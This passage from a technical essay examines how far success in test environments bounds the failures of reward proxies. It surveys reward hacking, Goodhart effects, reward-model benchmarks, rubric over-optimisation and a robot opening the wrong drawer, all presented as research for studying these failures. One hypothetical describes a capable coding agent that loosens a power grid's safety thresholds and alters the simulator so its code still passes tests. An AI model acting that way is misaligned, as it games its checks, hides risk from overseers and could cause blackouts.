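That figure is rough because the formula describes averages, not perfect records. A more detailed model that draws each family's failure rate from a beta distribution, with the same correlation, gives a bound of about 17 percent. If the nine variations in each family always passed or failed together, the designer would have only six results and a bound of 39 percent. A suite without failures provides no evidence about whether failures cluster, so the designer has to estimate the correlation from another source.

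*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family require the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Among the 12 best models, failures within a family had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20. With correlations in that range, the design-effect formula would give six families of nine environments a bound of about 9 to 13 percent on the failure rate.

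A flawed reward could easily produce stronger clustering than this. Mistakes on easy questions seem to depend on small details of each question, whereas a robot whose reward wrongly values lava may well go wrong on most maps where lava lies on the shortest route.

### Passing once and passing every time

A single pass also doesn't show that the system would pass again in the same environment. Kelly and colleagues had each of 18 models answer every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four questions in a family four times. The five models averaged 86 percent.

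The drop would have been larger if errors were independent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8 percent of single tries, and at that rate 16 independent tries would all succeed only 70 percent of the time. It actually got all 16 right on 92.4 percent of questions, because it mostly failed the same questions repeatedly. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. One try per question catches the first kind of failure but will often miss the second.

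The 86 percent is not an estimate of reliability in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had already made at least one model fail. However, 16 of the 18 models they evaluated came out after they had finished collecting the questions. They also counted refusals as failures, which lowered the scores of some of Anthropic's models by a few points.

Suppose the trained system misbehaves in 2 percent of runs in every environment of the imaginary suite. Running it once in each of the 54 environments would give a perfect record about a third of the time. But if people then used it 100 times in each environment, it would misbehave at least once in about 87 percent of the environments. The 5.4 percent bound still holds for the chance that one run in a new environment goes wrong, but not for the share of environments in which the system sometimes misbehaves. To bound that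 share, the designer would have to run the system in each environment about as often as people will use it there, and count the environment as a pass only if every run goes well. The sample size would still be 54, because the extra runs add no new environments.

### A guarantee for trained robots

Dividing the risk among candidates works for a list of 5,196 rewards, but the settings of a neural network vary continuously, and no finite list covers them. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, used a more general theorem to guarantee how well a trained robot will do in new environments. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Instead of a single policy, training produces a probability distribution over policies, and the robot draws its policy from that distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training environments,

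$$C_{\mathcal{D}}(P) \;\le\; C_S(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{D}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln\!\big(2\sqrt{N}/\delta\big)}{2N}}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- $C_{\mathcal{D}}(P)$ is the average cost in new environments from the population $\mathcal{D}$, for policies drawn from the trained distribution $P$. The cost in each environment has to lie between 0 and 1.
- $C_S(P)$ is the average cost in the $N$ training environments, which the researchers can measure.
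- $P_0$ is a distribution over policies that the researchers choose before seeing any of those environments. It need not be accurate, but a poor choice makes the bound looser.
- $\mathbb{D}(P\,\|\,P_0)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and $\ln 5196 \approx 8.6$ if training has picked one of 5,196 policies that started with equal weight.
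- $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong.

The square root is therefore a penalty for fitting policies closely to few environments. The same mathematics would cover a choice among rewards if the designer measured the true cost of the behaviour each reward produced. For 54 environments with no failures, no movement from $P_0$ and a 5 percent risk, the formula gives a bound of 23 percent. A tighter form of the theorem, which Majumdar and colleagues used for their reported results, gives 10 percent. Both are worse than 5.4 percent, but they don't require a held-out set and they apply to policies with continuous settings.

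In the experiments, the cost was 1 if the robot failed and 0 if it succeeded, so the average cost was the failure rate. One robot was a simulated ground vehicle with a distance sensor, which had to avoid 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. Another was a simulated arm that had to lift unfamiliar objects more than 2 centimetres off a table. The third was a small drone, whose policies the researchers optimised in simulation before flying it among real obstacles. Each guarantee had a 1 percent risk of being wrong.

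| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed failure rate | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 100 | at most 17.8% | 8.7% |
| Vehicle | 10,000 | at most 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Arm | 2,000 objects | at most 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Drone | 1,000 | at most 11.4% | 2 of 20 flights |

The guarantees held, and for the vehicle the gap nearly closed as the number of environments grew. The drone result is the weakest evidence, because 18 successes in 20 flights is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover those flights, because the researchers drew the training environments from a simulator, not from the netted area where the drone flew.

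Majumdar and colleagues also derived a version for new environments that come from a different population, provided that population is within a stated divergence of the original. They used it for a vehicle that met obstacles with an average radius 11 centimetres larger than in training. With 5,000 training environments, it guaranteed a failure rate of at most 19.7 percent, and the measured rate was 8.2 percent. But the divergence is infinite if the new population includes anything that could not occur in the original, so this version can't cover the first appearance of lava either.

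To trust a proxy, researchers must above all be able to measure the true cost in every training environment. They could here because it is easy to tell whether a vehicle has hit something. In some experiments they trained on a proxy, the distance to the nearest obstacle, because collisions alone gave the training method too little information, but they still calculated the guarantee from collisions. If success in CoastRunners were measured by the game score, the theorem would guarantee only a high score on new courses.

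### Very low failure rates

A failure rate of 5 percent might be acceptable in a game, but much of the software in aircraft and power stations has to be far more reliable. The number of passes needed for 95 percent confidence rises in proportion:

| Failure rate to rule out | Reward fixed in advance | Best of 5,196 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 226 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 11,546 |
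| 1 in a million | about 3.0 million | about 11.6 million |

Software engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or over a million years, on average before failing. Even testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see a single failure.

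A long record without failures also supports only modest predictions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for a time $t_0$ without failing. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the probability that it will run for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For an equal period, $t = t_0$, this is one half. The suite of 54 gives almost the same result. Under Laplace's prior, the chance that the next 54 environments all pass is 55/109, or about 50 percent, and for the next 540 it is 55/595, or about 9 percent. An impressive record before release may therefore be weak evidence about a system that will meet thousands of new situations in its first week.

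Strong prior knowledge would help, but then most of the confidence would come from the prior rather than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who can test for only a thousand hours, but wants to expect about a million hours without failure, must essentially believe in the million from the start. They apply the rule of succession again to see whether that belief could come from the success of earlier products made by the same methods. By that rule, a team whose last ten rewards all worked well could put the chance of success for the eleventh at 11/12. They think even this kind of estimate is probably optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones.

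Combining safeguards is another possible solution, but it helps less if they tend to miss the same failures. If two safeguards each miss one failure in 1,000, and they miss failures independently, both will miss only one in a million. Butler and Finelli examined this assumption of independence in software, where separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. In one of their examples, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. If the versions failed independently, joint failures would be about a thousand times rarer. A test lasting 100 years would have only about an 8 percent chance of revealing that the assumption was wrong. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. A monitor could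 likewise fail on the same inputs as the trained system it watches.

Computing has since become much cheaper, and a program that generates game levels can produce millions of them. If a system passed 3 million random levels, the designer could claim a failure rate below one in a million for levels from that generator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that simulation has made far more extensive testing feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software works correctly and whether the program that judges success can be trusted. With a reward proxy, whether that judging program can be trusted is often the main doubt from the beginning.

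### How bad the failures are

The failure rate counts a boat that finishes a lap short and a boat that sinks another as one failure each. Butler and Finelli note that the effects of a software bug can range from inconvenience to disaster, and a designer needs to know how often each kind occurs. The expected harm in a new environment is

$$\sum_k p_k h_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of a failure of kind $k$ and $h_k$ is the harm it does.

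A perfect record puts the same limit on every $p_k$. Suppose a minor failure costs \$100 and a catastrophic one costs \$10 million. After 54 passes, each could still happen in up to 5.4 percent of environments. At that limit, minor failures would cost an average of about \$5 per environment and catastrophic ones \$540,000. The passes may be all the evidence the designer needs about minor failures, but they provide almost no useful reassurance about catastrophes. The robot guarantee has the same limitation because it requires costs between 0 and 1. If the worst possible outcome is a million times as bad as a typical failure, a typical failure costs one millionth on that scale, and even a small penalty term would exceed it.

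Engineers respond by setting different limits for different consequences. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a single system would have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems. They also cite guidance for the British nuclear industry against assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs to be safer than that must also rely on other protections. A designer with a clean suite of 54 environments could similarly limit what the system can damage, so that a failure rate of a few percent would be tolerable.

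### Where the environments come from

All the bounds above depend on sampling test environments at random from those the system will meet. Langford calls independent sampling the "only unverifiable assumption" in his theory and warns that all his results depend on it. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use. They add that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one site to predict reliability at the other.

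Designers seldom choose environments at random. They pick games that are available, tasks that are quick to simulate, benchmarks that other researchers use and situations they have thought of. They may also drop environments that are broken or too hard to learn, and the reward could go wrong in some of those. Kelly and colleagues did the opposite and kept questions that made models fail. Either way, the failure rate in the suite can differ from the rate in actual use by an unknown amount, and adding more environments chosen the same way doesn't reduce the difference.

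A reward proxy that succeeds in a hand-built suite of environments harder than real ones may still fail in easier conditions. Engineers can test a bridge with more weight than traffic will ever put on it and infer that it will hold under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this reasoning works for software, which usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Reward proxies are probably more like software in this respect. For example, the CoastRunners lagoon, where the proxy failed, was no harder than the rest of the course.

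Even random sampling supports conclusions only about the population that the designer sampled from. If an agent had succeeded in 54 random levels from the original CoinRun generator, the 5.4 percent bound would have applied only to levels with the coin at the end. Designers can get closer to the right population by replaying real traffic, and they can use extreme-value methods to try to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test, but both approaches start from situations that someone has already recorded or generated.

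The cost of a gap in the population is easy to calculate if its size is known. Suppose that a share $s$ of the environments met after release are of a kind that the designer could never have drawn. In the worst case the system fails in all of them, so the bound on the overall failure rate is

$$(1-s) \times 5.4\% + s.$$

If $s$ is 2 percent, the bound rises to 7.3 percent. If $s$ is 10 percent, the bound rises to about 15 percent, and no number of passes could bring it below 10 percent. The designer has to estimate $s$ from knowledge of how people will use the system, because the 54 results contain no information about $s$.

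## Why a proxy can fail when it is optimised harder

The bounds in the last section apply only to behaviour that training had already produced. Suppose a designer gets 54 passes, then trains for ten times as long, or trains a more capable model, with the same reward and environments. The new system may do things the old one never did, and the 54 passes put no limit on how often those things go wrong.

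On course B of the invented boat game, circling hits more targets than racing. A boat with little training may learn to race without discovering this, and the designer would count the course as a pass. With more training, the boat learns to circle and the course becomes a failure. Real systems can change just as abruptly. Skalse and colleagues mention Half-Cheetah, a simulated running body that many researchers had studied before one team's version learned to cartwheel. That version beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator.

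### Why almost every proxy has a loophole

Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every pair of rewards is hackable once a system can act at random. This is easiest to see in their example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that switches from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is safer, because no switch can raise it and lower the true reward as long as the robot either definitely cleans or definitely skips each room.

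Now suppose the robot can randomise its actions. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it cleans only the attic, on half of days, it averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

The general argument rests on the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F_\pi(s,a)$$

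Here $F_\pi(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later occasions counting for less. A small change in the policy shifts these frequencies, and the reward determines what each shift is worth. If two rewards rank policies differently, some small shift increases the total under one reward and decreases it under the other. A policy that takes every action with positive probability can shift in any direction, including this one.

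The theorem still holds if we consider only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only policies that act with very little randomness. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. If the list has some variety in it, there is a safe proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The policies tested during training form a finite list, so a proxy can be perfectly safe on all of them and still fail on new policies that further training produces.

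Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its reward undervalues doing so. They worry more about simple, good behaviour that an agent learns early in training and later abandons, because the early results would lead designers to trust the proxy.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

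Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls as a policy is trained on a proxy. The frequencies $F_\pi$ of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction within it. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction until it hits a side, and then along that side.

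In an invented example with only two dimensions, an assistant has up to 12 hours to write a report and can spend $x$ hours on presentation and $y$ hours on checking facts. The proxy is $2x + y$ and the true reward is $x + 2y$.

| Stage of training | Presentation | Checking | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 12 hours in use | 8 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 |

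While the assistant has spare hours, training adds time to both tasks, and both rewards rise. Once those hours are used up, the assistant can raise the proxy only by moving time from checking to presentation. Each hour it moves raises the proxy by one point and lowers the true reward by one.

Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards, and stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below

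$$\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_{\text{proxy}} \rVert.$$

In the example, the proxy has length $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and the true angle is about 37 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of movement at first and 0.71 once the hours run out, so the rule stops training at exactly the right point. But a designer who believed the angle was at most 18 degrees would set the threshold at 0.69 and keep training to the end.

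The rule can also stop too soon, because it is designed to prevent a loss under every possible true reward within the angle. If the true reward were $3x + 2y$, stopping would give 32 and continuing would give 36.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated tasks, with randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure includes drops of any size, and random rewards may not resemble the ones people write, so it is weak evidence of how often real proxies fail this way. The stopping rule prevented every fall but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment.

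To use the rule, a designer therefore has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is, which the record of success was supposed to show. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from a few expensive direct evaluations, such as expert judgements.

### How a tiny average error can cause large regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a 2025 paper by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, is subtitled "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". A made-up case shows how regret can be high even when training error is low.

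Suppose a language model can give 10,000 equally likely replies to a prompt. For 9,999 of them, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the reward model scores each one exactly right. The last reply is worthless, but the reward model scores it 1. The reward model's average error is 0.0001, and it ranks at least 99.98 percent of random pairs correctly. The designer uses best-of-*n* selection, in which the language model writes *n* replies and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

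| Replies to choose from | Chance of returning the worthless reply | Average true value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | about 0 | 0.90 |

The prompt and the reward model are the same in every row. If a suite had 54 prompts with one such flaw each, a system choosing from 16 replies would pass all of them about 92 percent of the time, but a system that fully maximised the score would fail every one.

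Training can make a reward model less accurate by changing which replies are common. In a toy problem in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model was accurate on the initial policy's actions but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. The true reward rose and then fell. Retraining the reward model with more weight on the policy's current actions led to a nearly optimal policy in three rounds. The problem had a single situation and used a very small network, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

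### When a very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy

A designer can correct one worthless reply after seeing it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent so capable and a world so varied that nobody could find all the proxy's flaws in advance. In their model, the proxy depends only on the outcome, meaning the whole course of events, and not on how the agent brings it about. The designer chooses the proxy first. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

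One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for preventing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A capable agent could reduce them by loosening the thresholds, then change the simulator so that its code still passed. These changes would risk a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get even one change accepted.

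As in their other paper, Marklund and colleagues judge catastrophe against two reference points. Here the higher one, $V_0$, is the best that a system can expect to do if it knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. The lower one, $\bar V$, is what a capable agent achieves on average by maximising an unrelated reward, and they take it to be close to zero. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two, and prove that avoiding this requires

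$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\big).$$

The terms are as follows:

- $I(r^*;\hat r)$ is the amount of information, in bits, that the proxy contains about the true reward.
- $p_{\text{att}}$ is the average chance, across possible environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about a particular outcome. The bound uses the outcome for which this chance is highest.
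- $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no events with the given probabilities. It is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome.
- $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward at the lower reference point.

The first factor is large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. Suppose it can reach any given outcome in 1 environment in 1,000, and only 1 percent of outcomes are safe. If the designer has vetted the ten outcomes that the proxy ranks highest, the agent can reach one of them in only about 1 percent of environments. In the rest, it picks the highest-ranked outcome it can reach, which is unvetted and probably unsafe. If the designer vetted the top 1,000 outcomes, the agent could reach one of them in 63 percent of environments.

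The amount of information required is very uncertain. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Marklund and colleagues envisage far more for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities. Someone who says which of two replies is better provides at most one bit, so getting 4 billion bits this way would take at least 4 billion comparisons. But the information can come from any source, and a reward model built on a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text about what people want.

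The least realistic assumption seems to be that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this in a second theorem, which lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. They argue that the bound stays large if the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable. That is also a strong assumption, since a broad group should usually be easier to reach than any one outcome in it. If the agent could nearly always bring about even one kind of outcome, such as leaving the grid as it was, $1/p_{\text{att}}$ would fall to about 1. The designer would still have to define that outcome without leaving a loophole.

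Real systems differ from the model in other ways. No existing agent knows its environment completely. Designers revise their rewards between versions, and Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent that kept learning what people want would do better. They also note that most systems stop training before deployment and don't explicitly maximise anything afterwards, and they leave open when such systems are safe. I think the theorem is a good reason to doubt that a fixed proxy stays safe however capable the agent becomes, but I don't take it as a forecast for a particular system.

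A third result concerns weaker optimisation. Let $P_0$ be a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, and let optimisation pressure $\lambda$ shift it towards policies with a high proxy reward:

$$P_\lambda(\pi) \propto P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)}$$

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can do better than $V_0$ at some positive $\lambda$. They call this Goldilocks' law. Designers can't use the law to find that $\lambda$, and the improvement could be tiny. But it means that good results from moderately capable agents can't rule out catastrophe at full strength.

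### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Designers can also test a reward model before training a policy on it. A benchmark presents good and bad replies to many prompts and measures the reward model's static accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the good ones. The benchmark is a test suite for the proxy itself, and designers hope that training on a high-scoring reward model will produce a good policy.

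That hope failed for RewardBench, which in 2024 was the most widely used benchmark of this kind. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same Llama model, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the results. The reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce copies that people rated lower. People rated four of the nine copies slightly below the original model, though these differences were within the margin of error.

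Frick and colleagues had picked nine reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a correlation among nine similar scores is not very reliable. The same caution applies to the correlation of 0.77 between their own benchmark, PPE, and the human ratings. They compared many measures on those nine models, so the best ones probably look better than they would on new models. They also found, plausibly, that a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any area during training.

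*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unused questions from real users. When reward models were used to choose the best of 16 replies, one of two uses the paper compared, the benchmark scores of 113 models had a correlation of 0.87 with average results on seven other tests. Scores on the mathematics questions predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

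Malik and colleagues ran full training with 17 reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy being trained. Top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy if they had been built from a different language model than the policy, and a mismatch in training prompts also made results worse.

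Best-of-16 selection can make a reply at most 16 times as likely. Training has no such limit, so replies too rare to appear in a benchmark can become common. Static accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless in training, or even helpful. Measures that accounted for this usually predicted the trained model's performance better, but the correlation could still be weak.

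A static benchmark is therefore useful for rejecting poor reward models and for choosing one for best-of-*n* selection, but much less useful for choosing among decent reward models for full training.

### More accurate judges that train worse writers

A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested language models as judges of short stories. They first trained a large judge, called Gold, to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was right on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then used Gold's verdicts to train smaller judges. "Thinking" judges reason in writing before they choose, while "answer-only" judges just name the better story.

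Each judge then trained a story-writing policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. Throughout training, Gold rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess.

On human-written stories, thinking judges agreed with Gold more often than answer-only judges of the same size. But in seven of eight matched settings, Gold gave a higher peak rating to the policy trained by the answer-only judge:

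| Policy size (parameters) | Judge size (parameters) | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
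| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67 percent of comparisons. The intervals don't include variation from repeating the training.

The same reversal appeared between two versions of a single thinking judge. Its static accuracy rose from 79.2 percent after 250 training steps to 82.3 percent after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. Larger policies also peaked sooner under a thinking judge of fixed size. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the run ended at around step 460. One possible explanation is that more capable policies find a judge's weaknesses faster, but Raychev and colleagues did not test it.

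Harder optimisation didn't always hurt. With an answer-only judge, Gold's ratings generally rose when the researchers reduced the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Training with larger answer-only judges also produced better policies, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy.

The main caveat is that Gold is a learned judge, not a measure of how good the stories are. It is also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share quirks with the answer-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42, which is inconclusive. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. The researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference in results. The study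 therefore doesn't establish that answer-only judges produce better writing, but it does show that the judge that agrees best with Gold on human stories often isn't the one that trains the policy Gold rates highest.

### Rubric scores that keep rising

Another common proxy is a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks each answer against. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark, where both the training judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers.

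Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A designer who checked at step 240 would have found a proxy with an excellent record, but the next 360 steps would have made the policy worse.

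Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises. A bias that grows as the answers change could, and the stronger judge may have one because it is also a model. But the answers had visibly deteriorated. Late in training they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length. Some of the fall in score may be because the limit cut answers short.

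The proposed remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick always earns a reward. On the science questions, this raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points, but the score still fell by more than 16 points from its peak, so the remedy only slowed the decline.

Human judgment can also fail as a proxy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which human evaluators' scores rose by 9.4 points after RLHF, while a more reliable measure of quality fell by 1.8.

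### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A good enough measure of quality would have revealed the problem in the rubric runs, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the measured success rate rose while one kind of failure became more common. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a reward model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Training on these scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent. The share of attempts in which the robot failed at the task and opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1 percent. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

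Robometer looked accurate before training, scoring 0.850 at telling successes from failures on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognise. It scored only 0.539 at telling successes from wrong-drawer failures.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with the same exponential formula as in Goldilocks' law, applied to the robot's attempts instead of its policies. Under light pressure, a kind of behaviour becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the other attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, against 0.32 for all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt scored its group's average, a pressure of $\lambda = 2$ would raise successes from 17 to 30 percent of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent. The measured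 shares after training were about 27 and 25 percent.

Stronger optimisation can have a different effect because the highest scores then matter more than the averages. In a restricted version of the drawer task, one training method concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour. Wrong-drawer failures came to dominate, and success fell in both runs.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot arm. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 percent of 120 attempts, compared with 8.3 percent before training and 10.0 percent after training on task completion instead.

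Designers can use the formula to check a reward model before training. They let the untrained policy make a few hundred attempts, label the wrong-object failures, and see whether the reward model scores these above the attempts they compete with. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby, and Luo and colleagues predicted which of three arrangements would make wrong-cube stacks more common. These rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

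It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. But it covers only failures that someone has thought to label and that the untrained policy already produces. For example, a robot that learned to wrench the middle drawer off its runners would still count as a success.

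## Choosing environments that are likely to expose a flaw

A designer who doesn't know where a proxy is wrong can list several objectives they might plausibly have, then look for environments where those objectives require different behaviour. This works better than adding more environments of the same kind.

Lavaland, where Alice wrote a reward without thinking of lava, shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a lava square is equally likely to be worth −5 or +5 to her, which is one bit of uncertainty. A map without lava removes none of it. On the map where the direct route crosses one lava square, her choice between the two candidate rewards would remove about 0.72 bits on average. (It would remove nearly the whole bit if the model didn't allow for her sometimes choosing the wrong one.)

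### A program that proposes the next test

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments seen so far.
2. The program treats that reward as evidence and updates a probability distribution over possible true rewards, with the same formula as inverse reward design.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments and scores each by how much the designer's response to it should reduce the remaining uncertainty.
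4. It shows the designer the environment with the highest score.
5. The designer revises the reward, and the program returns to step 2.

If $w$ is the true reward and $\tilde w$ is the reward the designer would write after seeing environment $M$, the score is

$$H(w) - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[H(w \mid \tilde w, M)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty now and the second is the uncertainty expected afterwards. The program represents the distribution by 500 sampled rewards and works out what the robot would do under each of them in each candidate environment. That makes 32,000 planning problems per proposal, which took about four minutes.

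He and Dragan tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane of a three-lane road, past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. The program could choose from about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones. They compared its choices with random arrangements and with the most "difficult" ones, where the cars and cones were closest.

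He and Dragan first simulated the designer, so that they knew the true reward. In separate test scenes, rewards inferred from the scenes the program proposed led to less regret than rewards inferred from random or difficult scenes. They also did better than the designer's latest written reward. Then 14 robotics experts designed rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred, over four rounds with each method. Because the true reward was now unknown, He and Dragan counted how often the car broke any of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. The program's proposed scenes again gave the best results, with the fewest violations.

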